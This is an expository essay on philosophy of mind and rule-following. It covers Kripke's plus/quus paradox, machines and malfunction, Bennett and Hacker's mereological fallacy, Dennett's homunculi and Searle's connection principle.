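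A rule also requires that someone can think he is obeying it when he is not. Wittgenstein describes a man who moves one point of a pair of compasses along a line and draws another line with the other point, while carefully changing the opening of the compasses and keeping his eyes on the original line. The line may seem to him to determine every movement. Anyone who watches him sees no regularity and cannot learn to do what he does, and Wittgenstein suggests that we might deny here that the line is a rule. If the man's own impression of being right were the only test, nothing he did could count as a mistake.

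It is less clear whether other people have to supply the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, philosophers have argued since 1954 about whether Wittgenstein thought following a rule requires a community. He speaks of customs and institutions, but he also imagines people who talk only to themselves, whose language an explorer might learn to translate. On a reading that fits both remarks, a rule requires a regularity that someone else could learn and check, even if no one does.

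Wittgenstein also considered whether the difference between reading a word and guessing it lies in the brain. A practised reader and a beginner who guesses may have the same conscious experience, which suggests that different mechanisms are at work in them. He replied that such mechanisms are "only hypotheses" designed to explain what we observe. A machine that turned print into sounds might have read its first word when someone connected a certain wire. But we say that a pupil can read because of how he has come to respond to written words, and it makes no sense to ask which word he read first. Scientists can still look for the mechanism, but Wittgenstein's reply implies that "reading" is not a name for what they will find. The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker later used such remarks against cognitive science. The *Investigations* does not lay down strict definitions, however.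 Wittgenstein asks whether we should deny that prodigies calculate if they get the right answers but cannot say how, and answers only that there is "a family of cases".

### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) replaces the pupil with an ordinary adult. As Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the problem, this person has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. She now has to add 68 and 57, and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he says, she previously used the sign for a different function, quus:

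x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Both functions give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. Every sum she has done fits both, and they first give different answers for 68 and 57.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic wants her to name some fact about herself that both makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus and justifies her answer of 125. He does not dispute that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he grants that she remembers everything she has ever done and thought.

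She might say that she learned a procedure. To add 68 and 57, she counts out 68 marbles, then 57 more, and then counts the whole heap. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the usual result except when someone has made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the result is 5. This is Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations again. It doesn't help that plus is the simpler function. Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact to another, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function she meant.

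Quine's two grammars agreed on every possible sentence, whereas plus and quus differ, though only for sums she has never done. Her dispositions might therefore seem to settle which one she means. If anyone had asked her yesterday for 68 + 57, she would have said 125. According to the dispositional theory, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer such questions with the sum.

But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to add these, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there intact. In the same way, her dispositions might extend to sums she will never reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Boghossian's answer to Blackburn. The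 glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, but to add such numbers she might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but it doesn't follow that she is now a potential world champion.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9, writes 8, forgets the 1, adds the other two digits and gets 28. If what he means by "+" depends on what he is disposed to answer, he means a function for which 28 is the correct value, and he has never made a mistake. A defender of the theory could count only the answers Smith would give if he made no errors. But to know which of his answers are errors, we must already know which function he means.

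Kripke's most general objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas what she means determines what she should say. Almost everyone accepts that "green" is true of some things and false of others, but philosophers disagree about whether its meaning also obliges speakers to use it in a certain way. Daniel Whiting argues that it does, and Anandi Hattiangadi argues that it doesn't. Smith's case does not depend on this dispute, because a theory that makes 28 the right answer is mistaken about him even if nobody is obliged to give right answers.

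### Why a machine does not settle it

Wittgenstein warned that we talk as if a machine's future movements were already present in it, and forget that its parts may bend, break or melt. This thought lies behind the natural reply that an adding machine embodies the function plus, and that a brain might do so too. Kripke developed the point in a long footnote to his book and in a 1984 lecture in Austria. Burgess (2016) says in *Kripke on Functionalism* that Kripke was speaking for himself in the lecture rather than for Wittgenstein. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like states of a program, which different kinds of hardware can run.

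Kripke began with the limits of finite machines. A machine with fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit from the right, because it only has to remember whether to carry a 1. It cannot multiply numbers of any length, because it would have to keep track of more and more intermediate results. If a brain is a finite machine of this kind, no program in it gives the correct product in every case. An abstract machine with unlimited memory could multiply, but any physical version will sometimes malfunction and eventually break down. We can define "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the product of two numbers if both are below some enormous number, and otherwise gives 0. A physical machine's answers will therefore never show that it is multiplying rather than nultiplying.

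Kripke rejects the obvious answer, that the machine would give the product if it never malfunctioned, because a machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and its physical properties alone do not determine what that is. Burgess regards this as the crucial point of the whole discussion. The decimal calculator with its carry connection cut shows 115 for 68 + 57 and, like Smith, 28 for 19 + 19. It is broken if it is supposed to add, but works perfectly if it is supposed to add without that carry. We call it broken because its designers wanted it to add. If the same object had fallen from the sky, we could not tell from its wiring which description to use.

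Kripke thought that the difficulty about machines also applied to brains, because human beings did not design the brain and, as Burgess remarks, if a god did, we do not know what the god intended. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) treats this attack on functionalism as a corollary of Kripke's arguments about dispositions. Considered physically, a machine's program is a set of dispositions in its parts, including the ways those parts can fail.

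Claims about guidance partly survive this argument. An engineer can still find out by cutting wires that a calculator works in decimal rather than binary, and researchers can still find the signal that determines a digit in a neural network's answer. Kripke gives no reason to doubt these discoveries about causes, but they don't determine which outputs are mistakes. Linguists face the same problem when they say that a grammar covers sentences too long for anyone to utter, or that a speaker who stumbles has departed from her own grammar. Kripke noted that if the sceptic is right, linguists may need to reconsider their talk of rules and competence. They could reply that physicists also ignore friction when they describe an ideal pendulum, but physicists don't think that friction makes a pendulum swing incorrectly.

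### Communities, intentions and biological purposes

Kripke presented his reconstruction of a solution as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many scholars think he misread Wittgenstein. The paradox he took to be central is one that Wittgenstein, in the next paragraph, attributed to a misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Kripke's book "definitely unorthodox", but its current entry on private language describes every reading of Wittgenstein's argument as controversial.

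Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person makes it true that she means plus, and asks instead when we are entitled to say that she does. We may say so if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because, for example, a shopper who wants five apples has good reason to care whether the grocer's additions agree with her own. On this view, the community can treat Smith's 28 as a mistake because he goes wrong in a way other people recognise.

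The difficulty with Kripke's appeal to the community is that communities are also finite, and a whole community might forget to carry when adding. The conditions for saying "Smith means plus" also form a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes this our rule rather than one that changes next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Boghossian and Hattiangadi conclude that Kripke's solution presupposes the facts about meaning that it gives up.

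Crispin Wright's *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (1984) gave a more direct answer by appealing to intentions. Someone who intends to play chess tonight need not have every rule of the game in mind, yet she knows what she intends, and if she plays draughts she has not done it. She doesn't infer her intention from her past behaviour, so Wright saw no reason why she should have to infer from other facts that she intended "+" to stand for addition. Kripke had objected that meaning plus would be mysterious if it were a basic state that we cannot explain in terms of anything else. Wright agreed that something needs explaining, and in later work he asked how people can know, without effort or inference, about states that have to match what they will say and do in situations they have never considered. That is a real problem, but it concerns ordinary intentions as much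 as arithmetic, and few people would stop believing that they have intentions because of it.

Ruth Millikan looked for the missing standard in biology. Her *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) begins with male hoverflies, which chase passing females. A male sets his course by a rule that relates the angle of his turn to the movement of the female's image across his eye. He cannot state this rule and sometimes fails to conform to it, but Millikan argued that conforming to it is his biological purpose, because earlier males reproduced by doing so. A sceptic can invent a "quoverfly" rule that fits every turn any hoverfly has made but prescribes something else for an angle that has never come up. Millikan answered that the original rule explains why those earlier males succeeded, and the quoverfly rule's exception plays no part in the explanation. People did not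 evolve to do long addition, but they did evolve abilities to learn, and she held that these abilities can give people new purposes, including conforming to the rule for plus.

This answer gives Smith a standard to fall short of, which mere dispositions do not. Burgess denies that natural selection provides purposes at all. He argues that the inventor of the artificial heart meant it to pump blood, but a Darwinian can say only that a natural heart does pump blood and that animals with hearts tended to survive. Millikan could reply that by "purpose" she means just this kind of history. She would still have to show that history can distinguish plus from every rival, and explanations of past success may not be precise enough when a rival differs from plus only for numbers that nobody will ever encounter.

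Others accept that biology can supply standards but find them too weak. A heart that stops has failed to perform its function, but it has not made a mistake that it could recognise, and there is nothing it ought to have done instead. A hoverfly that turns too far does not treat the rule as its reason for turning. Biological purposes could therefore add a standard of success to guidance without making it rule-following in the full sense. That would be enough for many psychologists, who can say that the visual system misjudges a distance without thinking that it deserves blame.

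### People and their parts

Boghossian pointed out that the sceptic's argument relies only on a state or sign having content, not on what kind of thing has it. The argument applies to the sentence "68 + 57 = 125", to the belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 and to a carry signal in the brain, if that signal represents anything. A critic who says that no neuron determines whether someone is adding or quadding therefore has to explain what else about the person does. Otherwise the argument against subpersonal rules also counts against rules that people follow. Wittgenstein's point about interpretation is just as general. Everyone who applies a rule must at some stage act without consulting another rule, so the fact that a brain process operates blindly is no special reason to deny that it follows one.

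The proposed answers treat people differently from their parts. A person can belong to a community, know what she intends, explain her answer and change it when someone corrects her, but nobody can ask her visual system whether it meant plus or quus. Sellars's and Millikan's accounts exclude less, because trainers and natural selection can both shape what happens inside a person without the thing they shape grasping a rule. Neither account excludes machines in general. Some machines can now answer questions and accept corrections, but that doesn't settle whether a language model treats anything as its standard.

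Subpersonal processes also differ in how much they respond to correction. Measuring the bars in the Ponzo illusion does not change how long they look. But a child who says "sleeped" will come to say "slept" without thinking about it once she has heard adults say it often enough. What other people count as correct has changed how she produces the word, even if she never learns to state the rule.

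## The argument that only an agent can follow a rule, 1971 to 2007

When a woman sees that 115 is the wrong answer to 68 + 57, she can explain that she forgot to carry. No part of her brain can give such an explanation or accept a correction. Several philosophers who drew on Wittgenstein concluded from this difference that brains do not follow rules at all. Their argument has three premises:

1. A rule is a standard that separates correct performances from incorrect ones.
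2. Anyone who follows a rule must be able to break it, to recognise that she has broken it, and to cite it when she explains, justifies or corrects what she does.
3. No part of a brain can do these things.

It follows that no part of a brain follows rules. Philosophers call standards of correctness norms, so this is the normativity argument.

The first premise separates rules from laws of nature. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, recalls that as a child she added a cup of milk to an oatmeal cookie mixture when the recipe called for a tablespoon. The recipe showed what she had done wrong, and her mistake did not make it a bad recipe. If a planet moved in a way that Kepler's laws exclude, we would revise the laws or look for another force rather than say the planet had made a mistake. Tanney takes the distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who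 called the rules of cooking, etiquette and logic "performance rules".

The second premise concerns following a rule in the full sense. A broken calculator does not do this, because someone else has to notice its errors. The third premise then seems almost too obvious to need defending. Coulter (2008) argues in *25 theses against cognitivism* that the proper terms for describing what brains do are those of biochemistry, electrophysiology and anatomy. Brain functions enable people to understand sentences and judge distances, but they do not themselves parse sentences, calculate distances or follow rules.

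The argument still allows that something in the woman's brain might guide her by making her carry digits, just as the wiring in a decimal calculator makes it carry them.

### Kenny's little man

Part of the argument goes back to *The Homunculus Fallacy*, which the British philosopher Anthony Kenny published in 1971. Kenny objected to psychologists, physiologists and computer experts applying words that normally describe whole human beings to brains or electrical systems. He named the fallacy after the Latin for "little man", because its crudest form explains what a person does by imagining a smaller person inside her.

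Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, uses Descartes's account of vision to illustrate the problem. Descartes warned readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes in the brain looking at the images on the retina, but he also held that the soul encounters an image in the pineal gland. This seems to explain sight only if we picture the soul looking at the image as a person looks at a painting. What needed explaining "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin". Recognition raises the same difficulty. If I recognised a friend by comparing her with a mental picture, I would first have to recognise that the picture was of her.

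Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, points out that Kenny's term covers several errors. One is applying a word to something it doesn't fit, and another is giving an explanation that merely repeats what it was supposed to explain. Kenny accepted that misapplying a word is not strictly a fallacy, since a fallacy is a bad argument. But it encourages bad arguments, such as the inference that a man's brain must see because he does. A theory might avoid the regress of little men and still misapply the word "see", so answering one objection need not answer the other.

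Kenny distinguishes an ability from its possessor and its vehicle. A car can slow down, and the vehicle of this ability is its brake mechanism, the part that enables the car to do so. Similarly, a woman who can add possesses that ability, and her brain is its vehicle. If researchers found a circuit in her brain that kept track of carries, they would have found part of the vehicle. On Kenny's view, saying that the circuit adds would be as wrong as saying that the brake mechanism, rather than the car, slows down.

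### Hidden rules

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker applied this kind of criticism to linguistics in *Language, Sense and Nonsense* (1984). They argued that rules exist only where people use them as rules, for example to teach or correct someone, or to justify their own actions. In their view, linguists cannot discover hidden rules of English the way chemists discovered the structure of benzene, because a rule that no speaker has used as a standard is not yet a rule of the language. By this test, Chomsky's principle about silent traces and "wanna" is at best a description of how people speak.

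Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, lists the book among the main philosophical attacks on Chomsky. Cain defends Chomsky against Quine, Kripke and Wright with an account of rule representation that emphasises the causes of our linguistic abilities. Such an account could show that a grammar guides speakers, but it would not satisfy Baker and Hacker. They could accept all its causal claims and still deny that anyone had found a rule.

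### Wholes and parts

Hacker extended the criticism to brain research in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), which he wrote with the Australian neuroscientist Max Bennett. They collected remarks in which scientists describe the brain as if it were a person. For example, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Francis Crick says that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, J. Z. Young that it asks itself questions, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Bennett and Hacker called this the mereological fallacy, from the Greek for "part", because it ascribes to a part of something what makes sense only of the whole.

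Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, accept that parts can share some properties with wholes, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. But a clock's mainspring does not keep time, and an aeroplane's engines do not fly by themselves. They think that believing, knowing and deciding, like keeping time, belong only to the whole, because we learn what such words mean by learning which behaviour justifies using them. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it shows that she thinks the cat is there. A prefrontal cortex cannot toddle, look under a sofa or seem puzzled when there is no cat, so nothing it did could count as showing this belief.

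The philosopher John Searle objected that this confuses our evidence that someone is thinking with the thinking itself. Bennett and Hacker replied that a creature can think or be in pain without showing it, as long as it is the sort of thing whose behaviour *could* show it. Their reply meets the objection as Searle put it, but still makes possible behaviour a condition for having a mind. People who think of beliefs as inner causes have no reason to accept that condition.

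The mereological fallacy and the normativity argument often appear together, but they are different. The fallacy concerns parts and wholes, and it covers seeing and wanting as well as following rules. The normativity argument concerns what it takes to follow a rule, so it would count against the claim that a whole planet or oyster follows rules as much as against the claim that a piece of brain does.

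Bennett and Hacker deny that computers literally calculate or remember. They compare a computer to a filing cabinet, which stores information but remembers nothing, and to a slide rule, which gives results "without anyone or anything literally calculating". They argue that calculating requires grasping many concepts, understanding various operations, and knowing and following many rules. But they say that people who ascribe thought to a computer do not commit the mereological fallacy, since a computer need not be part of anything that thinks. They call someone who takes the brain to be a computer and then ascribes thought to it "doubly mistaken".

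The case against computers therefore rests on the claim that they understand nothing. The example of the slide rule doesn't establish this for every machine, because a slide rule can't answer a question about its result or do anything else that might show understanding. Bennett and Hacker discuss a little girl who calls her father a doctor and points to his office when asked where the doctor is. They allow that she believes, in an attenuated sense, that he is a doctor, even if she has a poor grasp of what doctors are. A machine that explains a sum and corrects it on request passes some of the same verbal tests. Bennett and Hacker could answer that it fails the others, or that its words only imitate understanding. To defend either answer, they would need an argument about that machine and, for a system with many components, a decision about what to count as the whole.

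### Dennett's committees

Daniel Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker at a 2005 meeting of the American Philosophical Association and in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007). He complained that they had overlooked his 1969 warning against confusing people with their brains. Hornsby notes that Dennett said at the time that this distinction was implicit in Ryle and Wittgenstein. Bennett and Hacker denied that his point was the same as theirs. Dennett had argued that brains are not in pain because pain is not mechanical, but they replied that a clock keeps time by wholly mechanical means and its mainspring still does not keep time.

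Dennett agreed that brains do not have beliefs in the full sense, but he thought some of their processes were similar enough to believing and deciding to justify stretching the words. Bennett and Hacker quote his example of a young child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor. In the same way, he thought, part of a brain could have a sort of belief about an open door just ahead. Sage's *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a review of the volume that collects the exchange, summarises Dennett's practical argument that it would be foolish to make scientists and engineers stop talking this way, because those who do so have produced new explanations and testable hypotheses.

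This way of talking applies what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We adopt it when we predict what something will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. A chess player takes this stance when she expects a program to move its threatened queen, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett was willing to take it towards a thermostat, as *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books mentions, because doing so works. Balderas Rosas explains that Dennett combines it with a design stance, from which we treat a system as built to perform a task and ask which subsystems perform it. The design stance is supposed to explain how the system does what the intentional stance specifies.

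Dennett's answer to the regress of little men, or homunculi, depends on combining the two. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), he quotes his own 1978 description of how a programmer might build a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer first divides the work among a committee of homunculi that evaluate, remember and oversee. Each homunculus is itself a committee of less clever ones, and the division continues until the members only have to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace them.

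Addition gives a simple example. Suppose an engineer says that a chip knows how to add binary numbers. She divides it into units that each handle one column and pass on any carry. The unit for the rightmost column has two components:

digit = 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise;

carry = 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Two switches in a row can do the second component's job, because current flows only if both are closed. She might say that the component notices when both inputs are 1, but no one thinks that a pair of switches notices anything. The chip adds correctly although none of its smallest parts knows anything about addition.

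Dennett later decided that committees were too orderly a model for the brain. He came to think neurons compete for energy and influence, unlike the parts of a computer, which get all the power they need. He still believed a machine could replace each neuron, so his answer to the regress did not change.

That answer rebuts the charge that little men explain nothing, because each step replaces an ability with simpler ones and the last step requires no intelligence. It does not establish that the components above the last step literally notice or remember. Tanney adds that it gives us no reason to believe that intelligent action needs such processes. Ryle had argued that acting intelligently cannot always require thinking about rules beforehand, because that thinking can also be done well or badly, and doing it well would require thinking about further rules. Replacing this prior thinking with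 a mechanism stops the regress, but the mechanism has little in common with the deliberation that made the theory seem plausible.

Tanney is right that the regress doesn't support any particular mechanism, but psychologists usually have other evidence. If damage to one part of the brain took away every sentence containing a certain word, as Evans imagined, that would be a reason to believe in a mechanism that handles the word, whatever had first suggested the idea.

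### Whether "sort of believing" explains anything

Bennett and Hacker replied that if parts of the brain only sort of believe and sort of decide, then statements about these beliefs and decisions are only sort of true, and it is unclear what follows from such statements. They asked whether a sort of belief gives part of a brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. They remarked that brains are also "sort of oceans", since they are grey and wrinkled and have currents in them. Resemblances are easy to find, so a scientist has to say which ones matter and what they explain.

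Bennett and Hacker tested Dennett's claim about scientific results on research by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In experiments, such a patient's left hand may respond to a picture that only the right half of the brain has received, and the patient may then invent a reason for what the hand did. Gazzaniga and Sperry proposed that the left hemisphere does not know what the right one has seen, and so makes up an interpretation. Bennett and Hacker answered that the cut fibres and the different functions of the two hemispheres already explain as much as anyone can at present. In their view, adding that one hemisphere knows something and the other does not only appears to explain more.

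This objection is strongest when an explanation ends with a psychological word. Saying that the hippocampus sort of remembers things for a short while does not explain how anyone remembers. The objection is weaker when the word describes a job and researchers go on to show how the brain does it, just as the engineer traces "noticing" to a pair of switches. Researchers who say that the visual system takes the upper bar in the Ponzo illusion to be further away can predict which bar will look longer, and roughly by how much. They could make the same prediction by saying that a signal for distance is larger for that bar, so the explanation comes from the calculation, though the psychological word may help them think of the prediction.

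### Malfunctions and mistakes

If a part of the brain could break a rule, the third premise would be in doubt. Fodor thought that a process follows a rule unconsciously if it contains a representation of the rule that helps to cause what it does. Planets contain no such representation, which is why they do not follow Kepler's laws. A malfunction might then count as breaking the rule, since the system would still contain the rule but fail to do what it prescribes.

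Tanney objects that Fodor treats rules and laws as the same sort of thing. Kepler's laws would not become rules for a planet even if something inside it encoded them and made it turn. The difficulty is clearer when the encoding is faulty. Suppose a calculator looks up the sum of each pair of digits in a stored table, and damage changes its entry for 8 + 7 from 15 to 14. It now shows 124 for 68 + 57. That answer agrees with the table but is still wrong, so the standard of correctness must come from outside the calculator. Its designers supply one, and on Millikan's account evolution could supply one for a brain.

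A person can depart from a standard without making a mistake. If the woman has a seizure while writing her answer and her pen leaves a 1 where she meant to write a 2, she hasn't misapplied the rule for carrying, because she wasn't applying it at that moment. A critic could say that all brain malfunctions are like the seizure. But when she forgets to carry, something in her brain has presumably also failed to do what it usually does. The mistake is hers because she was trying to add and can recognise what went wrong, and her brain's failure may explain it.

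Machines can detect some of their own faults too. A simple protected memory stores each binary digit three times. If it finds 1, 0 and 1, it takes the majority and changes the 0 back to a 1. Such a memory departs from a standard, detects the departure and corrects it, although it plainly doesn't understand anything. Defenders of the normativity argument must therefore say that recognising a mistake requires more than this, such as seeing *why* the result was wrong. Their argument then depends mostly on the demand that a follower be able to cite the rule.

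### Rules that nobody can state

Taken strictly, that demand excludes too much. People judge correctly whether something is crimson, smooth or a game, though few of them could define these words. As the philosopher Philip Pettit argues, we cannot define all the rules we follow in such judgments, because each definition uses further words that would need definitions too. If following a rule required being able to state it in other words, nobody could follow the most basic rules.

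A milder requirement is that a rule-follower be able to correct someone by example. A speaker who hears "Who do you wanna meet Bill?" can say that it sounds wrong and offer "want to" instead. She is treating something as a standard, but it need not be Chomsky's principle. *Having Linguistic Rules and Knowing Linguistic Facts* offers a clearer case, subjacency, a technical rule about how far a word such as "what" can move when we form a question. Speakers do not believe this rule even when they reflect on it. The paper concludes that linguistics is a theory of the rules we *have*, and that whether we follow them is a separate question. Baker and Hacker would have objected to the word "have", but the conclusion otherwise agrees with theirs.

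Infants and animals seem to be a harder case for the critics, since a six-month-old baby cannot correct anyone. But the critics can say that babies don't follow rules and still hold that they have minds. Tanney describes a cook who adds the right amount of milk by intuition. Someone else may measure the milk and write a recipe for less talented cooks, but the cook was not consulting a recipe in her head. Babies and animals could likewise do much of what they do well without consulting rules.

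A child at a stage between the baby and the adult says "sleeped", later corrects herself, and later still corrects her little brother. There seems to be no day on which she starts to follow the rule for the past tense. Bennett and Hacker accept that belief comes in degrees of this kind, and they would find it hard to deny that rule-following does too. This does not yet show that brains follow rules to a degree, because the child learns to speak, listen and correct people by degrees, while her brain does not do these things at all. It does mean that a machine which explains and corrects some of its answers but not others might follow rules to a degree.

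### Ordinary words in science

The argument starts from what we ordinarily mean by following a rule. Dennett questioned whether philosophers have the authority to say what we mean. According to Sage, he regarded claims about usage as empirical, so a philosopher who consults only her own sense of the language can get them wrong. Keestra and Cowley (2011) similarly object that Bennett and Hacker assume competent speakers agree about concepts such as consciousness, when individuals and groups vary widely.

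Sage also compares Bennett and Hacker's position to that of someone who dismissed the discovery that the heart pumps blood, on the grounds that only a whole body circulates blood and that the heart is the seat of love. The comparison is unfair, because their complaint is about words whose use depends on what people say and do. The rules of English never limited "pump" to whole animals, and Bennett and Hacker don't object to saying that a stomach digests food.

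Bennett and Hacker also allow scientists to introduce new concepts. Balderas Rosas lists four ways a researcher could avoid the mereological fallacy on their account: using a word in a derivative sense, extending it by analogy, giving it an unrelated second meaning, or using it as a metaphor. They require the researcher to say what the new use means and then keep to it. Bennett and Hacker think that Chomsky failed to do this with "cognize". They reject the comparison between cognizing and knowing because someone who cognizes a principle cannot state it, does not recognise it when told, never learned it and could not teach it.

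Such extensions can succeed, as "work" did in physics. In ordinary English, a porter who stands for an hour holding a heavy suitcase is working hard. Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, so he does no work on the suitcase while it stays still. This misleads nobody, because physicists don't use their definition to decide whether he should be paid. A psychologist can likewise define "inference" as a process that computes an estimate from other estimates by a certain formula, and then test whether the visual system makes inferences in this sense. But she can't conclude that the visual system has reasons for its estimates, or that it ought to have known better, unless her definition supports those conclusions.

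The critics' position leaves more room for cognitive science than its tone suggests. Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, accept that only people and other intelligent creatures think, but note that Bennett and Hacker's 2003 book did not directly address claims about computation and mental representation. Trigg and Kalish propose treating computations in the brain as conditions that enable a person to think, not as thinking itself. Researchers could then keep looking for these computations, and even call them cognitive, since they make cognition possible. Bennett and Hacker replied to their opponents in the 2022 second edition of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* and stood by their charge of a mereological fallacy.

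## Searle's tests for unconscious rules, 1980 to 1997

John Searle agreed with Bennett and Hacker that brains do not follow most of the hidden rules that cognitive scientists ascribe to them. He reached this view by asking whether a creature could become conscious of a thought, while they asked what it could do to show that it was thinking.

Searle's view of programs goes back to his Chinese room argument of 1980, which he retold in Scientific American (1990). He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the book he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, although he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The systems reply is that the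 man is only a component of a system, and that the whole system of man, book and baskets understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness* (1990), objects that two entities at different levels can consist of the same matter, as the man and the system in his head would. Searle held instead that a program's symbols are about something only for the people who use them, so their intentionality is derived.

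### The connection principle

In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) argued that any unconscious state with intentionality of its own must be accessible in principle to consciousness. He called this the connection principle. It counts against both Rock's perceptual inferences and Chomsky's grammatical rules, since nobody seems able to become conscious of either.

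The argument relies on the fact that a man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, perhaps because he doesn't know that they are the same thing. Every belief or desire presents its object under some aspects and not others, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. Rules have an aspectual shape too, so anyone who says that one of Quine's two grammars guides native speakers is claiming that their brains represent English in one way and not in another, equivalent way.

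Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), sets out the argument in seven steps:

1. Some things have intentionality of their own, while others only behave as if they did. Water running downhill seems to look for the easiest route, but it is not looking for anything.
2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have intentionality of their own. A man in a dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
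3. All states with intentionality of their own have aspectual shape.
4. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, never amount to an aspect. Anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O.
5. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about neurons.
6. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspectual shape only because it could be a conscious thought.
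7. What exists in the meantime is a brain state capable of causing such a thought, much as bleach in a bottle is capable of whitening cloth.

Searle's argument depends on the inference to the sixth step. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, asks what Searle means when he says that facts about neurons are not enough for an aspect. Searle may mean that a description of someone's neurons does not logically imply that he wants water rather than H₂O. But this is equally true when the desire is conscious, and Searle believes that the brain causes conscious desires, including their aspects. An unconscious brain state might cause an aspect in the same way. Alternatively, Searle may mean that neurons cannot cause aspects. If this applies to all neurons, it contradicts his own view of conscious desires. If it applies only to the neurons involved in unconscious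 states, he has assumed what he set out to prove. Ludwig believes that the connection principle is true but needs a different argument.

Searle would also have to show that only consciousness could supply the aspect. Dennett (1993), in his review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, saw no good reason to rule out unconscious descriptions. For example, a brain might contain one symbol for water connected with taps and thirst and another connected with chemistry, and only the first might lead the person to go to the kitchen.

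Searle's answer to a related objection suggests what he would say about such symbols. He imagines a zombie, a creature without consciousness, that someone has programmed to say that it wants water but does not want any H₂O. He argues that nothing settles what the zombie means by either word. Quine had argued that all the facts about a speaker's behaviour are compatible with different translations of her words, so a word we translate as "rabbit" might equally mean "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle accepts this conclusion for zombies but not for us, because we are conscious. But Kripke's sceptic counted conscious thoughts among the facts that fail to settle whether someone means plus or quus. Searle assumes that consciousness gives thoughts a definite meaning, but he would need to explain how.

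### Block and Chomsky on access "in principle"

Searle accepts that repression or brain damage can keep a mental state from ever becoming conscious. He also imagines healthy people whose brains are in the same state as ours when we want water, but who can never feel the desire. In his view, something blocks their desire from becoming conscious, but the desire is still accessible in principle, because that type of brain state can produce a conscious desire.

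In *Consciousness and accessibility* (1990), the philosopher Ned Block used this reasoning against Searle. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they leave it out of words formed from verbs that end in "-ng". If you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they call someone who does it a "blinger", without a hard "g", so they are not just relying on memorised words. Block imagines people who are conscious of using this rule, and whose brains are in the same state as ours when they do. By Searle's reasoning, a blockage keeps us from being conscious of the rule, but it is accessible to us in principle. The same argument applies to any rule in cognitive science. Searle could reply that this state cannot produce a conscious thought in us, but then he would have to say the same about the people who never feel their desire for water.

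Block also asked what Searle meant by "conscious". In one sense, a state is conscious if the person can use it in reasoning and report it. Two states could then differ only in that one is connected to the mechanisms of speech, and it is hard to see why this connection should give it a content that the other lacks. In another sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block doubted that anyone knows which states these are. He cited an experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett in which people heard different material in each ear and attended to only one ear. They could report little about what they heard in the other ear beyond superficial features, such as whether the voice was male or female, yet the words affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the attended ear. For all we know, Block suggested, there was something it was like to understand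 the unattended words.

Searle replied that he meant only the awareness that begins when we wake and ends when we fall into a dreamless sleep. He argued, plausibly, that someone who drives to work "on automatic pilot" is still faintly conscious of the traffic, or she would crash. But this does not address the strange possibility that parts of the brain might have experiences they cannot report. Searle cannot rule that out by asking people what they notice.

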